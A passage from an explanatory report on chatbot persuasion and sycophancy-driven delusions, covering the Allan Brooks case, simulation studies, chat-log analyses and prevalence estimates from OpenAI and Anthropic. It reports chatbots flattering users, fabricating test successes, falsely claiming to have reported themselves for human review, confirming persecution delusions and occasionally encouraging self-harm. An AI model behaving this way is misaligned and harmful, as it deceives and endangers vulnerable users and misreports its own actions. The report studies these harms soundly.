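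Persuasion also depended largely on facts in the conspiracy experiments. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the same experiment's standard version. Telling the model to be brief did not detectably weaken the effect, even though it cut the number of claims by a third. This is compatible with Hackenburg's finding that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. On such a curve, a drop from 26 claims to 18 reduces persuasion much less than a drop from 37 to 12.

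In their comparison of chatbots with advertisements, Chen and colleagues found that the fact-based instructions from the *Science* study did not make every model more persuasive. They gave these instructions to half of their chatbots. Claude, Gemini and Grok became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

True claims had little advantage over false ones. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Someone who hears three dozen claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

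In the *Science* study, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. But models that make more claims tend to get more of them wrong. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. AISI suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material instead. For a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

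Political persuasion by chatbots may be partly manipulation, because a conversation full of claims can mix rational persuasion with misrepresentation, and participants apparently couldn't tell the difference. The method that weakens belief in conspiracy theories can probably also strengthen it, since models convinced people to believe such theories in another 2026 study that Costello worked on.

A small model can also be an effective persuader. The *Science* researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-source model. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who runs such a model privately doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards.

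### How much remains after a month or a year

Most of the change fades. The experiments that contacted participants again give a fairly consistent picture.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025), immigration | About 13 points | About 5 points | Five weeks |
| *Science* study | About 10 points | 36% to 42% of the immediate effect | One month |
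| *Nature* study, US presidential candidates | Nearly 4 points | About a third of the immediate effect | Several weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | Median of ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 21.3 pence | No detectable effect | About 4.5 months |

Roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect thus lasts about a month, and about 14% lasts ten months. The ten-month figure is imprecise, since the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't preregister the follow-up, although they had preregistered the main experiments. Still, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, and the AI's effect outlasted that of the human persuaders, which fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

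The ten-month result helps address a common doubt about such experiments, that participants just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. People would be unlikely to keep that up for ten months. The result also shows that one conversation has little lasting effect. The donation result is consistent with this. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked with Claude did not donate a statistically significantly larger share of it.

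Teng and colleagues found that the effect on moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. They describe it as growing stronger, but the ratings moved only slightly further in the chatbot's direction between the first and second measurements, and that change was not statistically significant. Two weeks is also too short to compare with the other studies.

The fading of a chatbot's persuasive effect matters less for winning an election than for changing beliefs long term, because a campaign can time its conversations for the final days before the vote. But other campaigns are also competing for the same voters' attention then.

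### The cost of finding someone to persuade

All these participants were paid to have the conversation. Chen and colleagues built their 2025 framework around this problem, using a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. To include reception, the researchers estimated what it costs to gain one supporter who still agrees about five weeks later:

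1. In their survey experiment, a video of a person and a chatbot conversation each left support about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks.
2. Viewers outside a survey pay less attention to a video, so the researchers kept only 1% of its effect. This leaves 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views.
3. Campaign practitioners put the price of video advertising at $50 per 1,000 views. Each new supporter therefore costs $100.
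4. For the chatbot, the researchers kept the full 5 points, or one new supporter for every 20 conversations.
5. A conversation cost $3.68 when they recruited people with ordinary advertisements on Meta's platforms, $2.64 when the advertisements offered a dollar, and $2.39 on Prolific. Each new supporter therefore costs about $74, $53 or $48.

The apparent advantage of $48 to $74 over $100 depends heavily on the second and fourth steps. The researchers reduced the video's effect by 99% but did not reduce the chatbot's. The later journal version gives almost the same dollar figures, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.

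They used the lowest of the experts' estimates because field experiments usually find that campaigns have minimal effects. With the median estimate of 14%, the video gains one supporter for about every 143 views, at a cost of about $7, which is far cheaper than any of the chatbots.

The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too. People recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the Prolific participants, or harder to persuade. Even under the 1% assumption for video, the chatbot loses its price advantage once its effect falls below about half of the survey result for Prolific users, or about three-quarters for people who answered the unpaid advertisement. Newer models are more persuasive, though, and one that is 1.5 times as persuasive would cut the cost per supporter by a third.

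Reaching enough people is also difficult. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. If a campaign showed the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults and they responded at the same low rate as in the test, it would start about 1.1 million conversations and gain about 57,000 supporters. That is more than the 21,000 the researchers expected from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people, but only 0.04% of the adults who saw the advertisement. The estimate of 57,000 may also be too high, because a university placed the advertisements in the test and people tend to trust universities more than campaigns.

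### The exposure objection

Ben Tappin, a co-author of the experiments with debaters and canvassers, argues more generally that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a message varies far more across digital content than how persuasive it is. Consistent with this, the most persuasive model in Chen, Kalla and Le's immigration experiment had an effect only about 1.2 times that of the least persuasive, while views of the Fish Food tweets differed by a factor of roughly 2,600.

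Tappin has also argued that whether a persuasive chatbot does harm or good depends on what would have happened without it. Even a partly inaccurate chatbot could leave a voter better informed if the conversation replaces an hour of misleading campaign advertising, but the same conversation could do harm if it replaces a careful newspaper article. The experiments can't settle this because they compare a persuasive conversation with one unrelated to politics.

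Simon adds that people avoid information they disagree with and find reasons to dismiss it, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way. He also compares the current worry with the fear of microtargeting that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Microtargeting uses personal data to aim political messages at individuals, and later research largely debunked the claims about how powerful it was.

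There is some evidence that distrust weakens persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT persuaded people less when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased. If politicians keep attacking chatbots as partisan, earlier experiments may overstate how persuasive chatbots will be.

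But distrust doesn't seem to protect people completely once they are in a conversation. In the conspiracy theory research, a chatbot still reduced belief by an estimated 10.7 points among people with relatively low trust in AI. Telling participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human. Simon's point about avoidance is therefore stronger than his point about dismissal. People who dislike an argument can choose not to start the conversation, and survey experiments rarely measure how many would do so.

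Campaigns may find better ways to start chatbot conversations with voters than advertising on Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 NPR report on campaigns' use of AI to text voters, and a case study by a company called Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. More people might reply to a text message because it reaches their phones without their having to click on an advertisement. A campaign could test this in a field trial by texting a random half of a list of voters and then surveying both halves, including everyone who never replied. The difference between the halves would measure the combined effect of reception and acceptance, so experts wouldn't have to guess how much of an effect found in a survey would persist in a real campaign.

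The objection is weaker for a company whose chatbot people already use every day. But most of these users come for help with a task or a question, and nobody has told the chatbot to change their politics. The effects of chatbots instructed to persuade therefore can't simply be multiplied by the number of ChatGPT users.

The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when someone returns to the same chatbot repeatedly. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users build trust and relationships with them. A campaign would have to pay for each of these conversations, while ordinary users return on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or increase a change in attitude.

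## Delusions that grew over weeks of chatbot conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Nobody had told ChatGPT to convince Brooks of anything, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were instructed to persuade, in conversations that lasted minutes. His case offers unusually detailed evidence because he gave more than 3,000 pages of transcript to the *New York Times* and to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI.

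### Three weeks with ChatGPT

The *Times* report also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dates and further quotations. The conversation began on May 6, after Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this the turning point, when ChatGPT went from straightforward answers to flattery. Within 36 messages of the first question about pi, it was comparing Brooks's ideas with those of the most advanced thinkers in physics. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that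 he was "not even remotely crazy" and pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

Over the next few days, ChatGPT produced apparent evidence for the theory. It guided Brooks through running code he couldn't understand, and by May 8 it was telling him the theory was worth patenting. Its programs were real at first, but when they made little progress in breaking encryption, it reported successes that hadn't happened. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the *Times* consulted, found that the work mixed the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones. Brooks lacked the training to notice this. On May 13 he asked whether the discovery might be role-play that existed only within the conversation, and ChatGPT assured him it was real.

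If Brooks could break encryption, the world's banks and governments would be in danger. ChatGPT told him to warn the authorities and drafted the messages, which he sent to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others. One person replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT explained the silence from the rest as a sign of how serious the findings were, which gave Brooks a reason to see it as confirmation of the theory when it should have counted against it. On May 17, ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through his curtains for a black van before leaving the house.

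Brooks looked for outside opinions, sending screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but by then Brooks trusted ChatGPT more than him, and ChatGPT wrote Brooks a long explanation of why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur. Brooks also asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that if the theory worked, he would have one of the greatest minds in history.

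After ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a radio signal from space, Brooks wrote to dozens of junior researchers about it. None answered, and his belief began to fail because he couldn't explain away their silence. On May 24 he started a new chat with Gemini and asked, more neutrally, how likely such a framework was to be wrong if someone had developed it with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%." Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that the work was worthless.

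When Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it claimed to have submitted the conversation for human review, which it could not do. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found these claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature since he left, which it had not. Adler also ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label messages, on a conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%.

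Much of this fits the definition of manipulation, since ChatGPT misrepresented both its test results and its own abilities.

### How agreement becomes evidence

Training on user approval had made ChatGPT sycophantic. About a week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered users too much, but the version he used still flattered him.

A user who doesn't know about sycophancy may treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot endorses 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the idea is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each endorsement multiplies the odds by four:

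| Endorsements | Odds that the idea is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Now suppose the chatbot endorses everything. It is as likely to endorse a false idea as a true one, so its endorsement is no evidence that an idea is true. A user who knows this should stay 10% confident in the idea however often the chatbot agrees.

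The calculation in the table also treats the endorsements as independent. Even if a chatbot could tell true ideas from false ones that well, repeating its verdict in the same conversation would add little evidence. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and the answers may have felt like 50 confirmations even though they all came from one source.

The answers also depended on one another, because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene. By the second week, the conversation contained a long story about a historic breakthrough, and advice to get some sleep would have fit it poorly. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature earlier that year that could bring material from old chats into new ones, so a new chat didn't necessarily give Brooks a fresh start.

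To test whether other chatbots would have behaved differently, the *Times* gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation and had each write the next reply. Both confirmed the supposed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had, whatever point in the conversation they started from. The *Times* concluded that Gemini could break the delusion on May 24 because the first message contained the whole story. That can't be the full explanation, since Gemini had praised Brooks when he first asked it about the theory. Brooks later realised that his earlier questions had been leading.

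### Why careful reasoning does not fully protect users

It is tempting to conclude that only a careless thinker could end up where Brooks did. Two mathematical models suggest otherwise.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of reality. When the user states a hypothesis, the chatbot produces examples to match it, and each one makes the user more confident. Across many users, the share who favour each hypothesis doesn't change on average. If 30 in 100 start with a false idea, about 30 will still hold it afterwards, but more firmly.

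Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind them. GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence in each later round. The rule was that all three numbers were even, so someone who guessed "increases by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 would get apparent support for a wrong answer.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
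|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to validate the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot raised participants' confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did, but its users found the rule only a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. The version told to make people feel clever did no worse than the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably did more harm than the compliments. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, but not enough to explain the gap. The five-minute puzzle is still a very mild version of what happened to Brooks.

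Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts at 50%. Each conversation has up to 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief.
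2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It either reports one of them at random or, if it is being sycophantic, makes whichever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a user who starts at 50% becomes over 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous after twelve more replies against vaccines than for them. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot almost never caused a spiral, while one that was always sycophantic caused it about half the time, because the user became certain of whichever opinion she stated first. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic,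 the rate was significantly higher than for the impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but didn't prevent them, since it could still select the truths that suited the user. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals without preventing them. In the earlier example, the informed user's beliefs don't change at all because that user knows the chatbot endorses everything. The simulated user has to work out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot is. She notices constant flattery fairly easily, and spirals became less common once about 60% of replies were sycophantic. Occasional flattery is harder to discount because the other replies are informative.

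Brooks was partly informed in this sense. He suspected that ChatGPT was role-playing and once told it that it had become a "hype man," yet he kept talking to it. The simulation can't show how often real people spiral into delusion, because its user learns only from the chatbot and, unlike them, can't ask a friend or read a book.

Experiments on everyday judgement have found similar effects. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50% more than people judging the same situations did. Sycophantic replies made participants more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and, as Batista and Griffiths note, rated them as less biased. These experiments are stronger evidence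 of cause and effect than a single case, but the changes they found are much smaller than a break with reality.

A chatbot's agreement may also change how users feel about other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares chatbots that affirm users' views with neutral ones. If the effect in its title is common, users may withdraw from people who could correct them, as Brooks did from his brother.

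### Chat logs from 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a Gemini model to label the messages with 28 categories. Its labels matched the majority human judgement in 78% of the 560 cases they checked.

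About 15% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. More than 70% of chatbot messages had at least one marker of sycophancy, but this figure probably overstates the flattery, because one of the markers was summarising what the user had just said, which a good listener also does.

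When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have been the most likely to express it.

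Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people to examine whether the user or the chatbot drove the delusions. They couldn't ethically run an experiment, so they relied on the timing of messages. Delusional messages from the chatbot helped predict delusional messages from the user, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. A model with influence in both directions also fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

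| Direction of influence | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Turns until half the effect of a message is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | About 3 times | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | About 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | About 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | About 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A delusional message from a user had a very strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more to keep the delusion going. This agrees with the *Times* test, in which two other models continued ChatGPT's story. It suggests that reducing flattery wouldn't be enough, and that a chatbot also has to be able to abandon something it has already said.

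Timing is still weaker evidence than an experiment. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on a delusional theory, the topic alone could make both sides' messages delusional until they change the subject. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

### Whether chatbots cause the delusions

Neither chat-log study included people who used chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. The logs therefore can't show how these 19 people differed from those users, or how many of the 19 would have become unwell anyway.

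Columbia Magazine reports that researchers at Columbia University have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people affected were already close to serious mental illness. Technology has often supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Milton notes that psychiatric patients in Vienna in the 1910s believed projectors and X-rays were controlling them. Some recent cases do involve earlier illness, such as that of Tom Millar, a former correctional officer in Ontario who had post-traumatic stress disorder before ChatGPT called him a visionary physicist. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, had no history of mental illness, but a first episode can occur in someone without a diagnosis.

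Prior vulnerability doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because someone close to a breakdown might never have had one without months of encouragement. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) warns that chatbots' tendency to validate users puts vulnerable people at risk, including those with severe psychiatric conditions. That warning is compatible with the Columbia researchers' view.

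Heavy use could also be a symptom of mania. A person in a manic episode may sleep little, talk for hours and feel on the verge of a great discovery, which would produce a transcript much like Brooks's. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also noted that Brooks was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. Vasan still thought ChatGPT had turned a "little spark" into a "full-blown fire." Brooks's therapist, who first saw him in July, after the belief had collapsed, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

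The order of events suggests that ChatGPT played a large part. It was already praising Brooks in the first conversation, before he started missing meals and sleep and using more cannabis. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. But Brooks kept asking for evidence and gave up his belief within about half an hour of getting a clear answer against it. His belief seems to have come more from three weeks of false evidence than from an inability to respond to evidence. This is only one case, though, and people who recover and hand over their transcripts may differ from those who don't.

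Psychiatric records don't depend on people volunteering their stories. Olsen and colleagues, whose study Moore and colleagues cite, reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Clinicians are evidently seeing such cases, but the notes record their impressions and can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The patients were also already in psychiatric care, so the study provides little evidence about people with no history of illness. The count could also be too low, because psychiatrists who never ask about chatbots have nothing to record about them.

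On this evidence, chatbots probably intensify and prolong delusions in some people. It is still unknown whether they can start a delusion in somebody who wasn't vulnerable. AI companies could help answer this because they hold the logs of both harmed and unharmed users. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

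### Whether newer models still do this

OpenAI says that its work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced improper responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%, according to Milton. Adler has warned that AI companies are more likely to publish findings that make them look good, according to Santa Clara University.

Independent researchers have found uneven progress. A team from the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with a simulated user who had symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model responded more safely, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. In another test, which McGill University describes, a simulated user told Gemini they were going to the tallest building to share their message with the world, and Gemini wished them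 "profound clarity." Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, but had too little data to compare the two models.

Researchers usually test models through the developer interface (API), but a model can behave differently there than in the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Twenty turns is a lot for a test, but far fewer than the more than 5,000 exchanges Brooks had with ChatGPT.

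Mehta and colleagues recommend replaying real delusional conversations to see whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a false belief. A test that presents a delusion in a fresh chat is more like the neutral question Brooks asked Gemini on May 24. A model could pass that test and still fail partway through a long conversation, as Claude and Gemini did when the *Times* had them continue parts of his.

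## How often chatbots distort beliefs in ordinary use

Transcripts from people who came to harm can't show how many users have similar conversations. AI companies could count those conversations in their chat logs, but OpenAI didn't at first. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

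### One week of ChatGPT users

The first estimates appeared in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They cover three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) | 1.2 million |
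| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column is based on 800 million weekly users, a figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, as Santa Clara University notes. For psychosis or mania, 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February but gave no new percentages. DoNews (2026) reported over 1.2 billion by December. If the share for psychosis or mania were still 0.07%, that would be 840,000 people, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially.

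The same person can appear in many of these weekly totals. If every week looked like this one, the number of different people over a year could be from 560,000 to 29 million.

The shares of messages are smaller than the shares of users because someone in a crisis also sends ordinary messages. For psychosis or mania, the share of messages is one-seventh the share of users, so a company could accurately report only the share of messages and make the problem look seven times smaller.

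Rare events are also hard to count accurately. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. In a hypothetical example, 500 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The system finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. It would report 700 users, or 0.07%, and three in seven would be false alarms. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates needed to correct its reported figure.

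### Signs of illness and harm from a chatbot

Even a perfect count of these users would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. It would include someone who was already ill, described their symptoms and got good advice. It might also miss someone like Allan Brooks for much of his three weeks, because the estimate covers possible emergencies and OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal.

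Estimating harm also requires knowing how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI reported a reduction in unsatisfactory replies but didn't say how common they were before. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose test cases on which models were likely to fail, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Some users would show signs of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, one of several disorders that involve psychosis. That figure counts everyone who has the illness at a given time, so it is a better comparison for a weekly share of users than the number of new cases in a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had schizophrenia at the same rate, about 2.4 million would have it, more than four times the number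 OpenAI estimated to show signs of psychosis or mania.

This means that existing illness could account for all 560,000 people. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT protects people from psychosis, because many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week, and others don't use chatbots or don't mention their symptoms to one. The total could just as well include many people whom ChatGPT harmed. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened the symptoms of 5% of them, that would be 28,000 people, and we couldn't tell from OpenAI's figures.

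Hospital records provide evidence independent of the chatbot companies. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed patient records to estimate how often chatbots played a role in psychosis, in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Chatbots were associated with worsening symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of the cases involved a first episode, according to Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. People in a first episode usually have no diagnosis to tell a chatbot about, so a safeguard that relies on users disclosing their illness would miss them.

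The 61% doesn't show that chatbots caused these episodes, since everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### Distortion in 1.5 million Claude conversations

OpenAI's estimates describe users' condition, whereas Anthropic has studied its chatbot's behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment," which occurs when a conversation makes users' beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgements or actions less true to their own values.

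One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland (reality distortion), pressure them into putting economic needs above a landscape they care about (value distortion), or draft a public comment that misstates their position (action distortion).

The researchers could rarely see a user's real values or later actions, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort. They used Claude models to do this in three steps:

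1. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion. Reality distortion was severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion or fabricated information.
3. In moderate and severe cases, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

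| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In the whole sample, about 1,140 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion. About 720 conversations, roughly a tenth of those with moderate or severe potential, contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never mention it to Claude.

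Claude tended to distort reality by agreeing too readily with what a user already believed, or by giving precise answers about things nobody could know. It seldom did so by inventing facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, so a typical case was probably more about a partner's motives than a theory like Brooks's. But in some severe cases, Claude spent dozens of exchanges confirming users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

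Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated, since they asked for Claude's judgement and usually accepted it. Confirming a delusion can still be manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any type of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. A chatbot that people mostly use to discuss their private lives could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved no worse on any topic.

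### A rising trend and satisfied users

Because Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards more personal topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued gradually for several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause.

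The mix of conversations that people choose to rate may also have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 4% because only 500 rated conversations remain, even though the number of disempowering ones is still 20. This could reconcile the trend with Anthropic's statement that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models.

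Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, which is unsurprising because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Users can't mark Claude down for a distortion they haven't noticed, so a company that relies on complaints or satisfaction scores would miss much of this harm.

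Ratings like these could also affect how future models behave. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Training on these scores would therefore probably neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

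### Automated ratings and missing follow-up

Sharma and colleagues compared the automated ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one severity level. The severe rates could still be inaccurate, because a severe conversation rated "moderate" is only one level off. Opus rated about 6,100 conversations as moderate for reality distortion. If a tenth of them were really severe, the number of severe cases would rise by more than half. Errors in the other direction would lower it.

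The rating model may also share the weaknesses of the model it rates. An earlier Claude model endorsed Brooks's supposed breakthroughs, and Opus could similarly fail to flag a false belief in someone else's conversation, though the human checks should catch some of these errors.

The study also counts conversations rather than people. The 1,140 severe conversations could have come from 1,140 users, or from 114 users who had ten each. The researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, so a delusion that builds up over weeks might look mild in each chat. OpenAI acknowledges that its own safeguards face a similar difficulty, because signs of risk can be spread across messages or become clear only over time. It has tested safety summaries that give ChatGPT more context, but that work focused on self-harm and harm to others.

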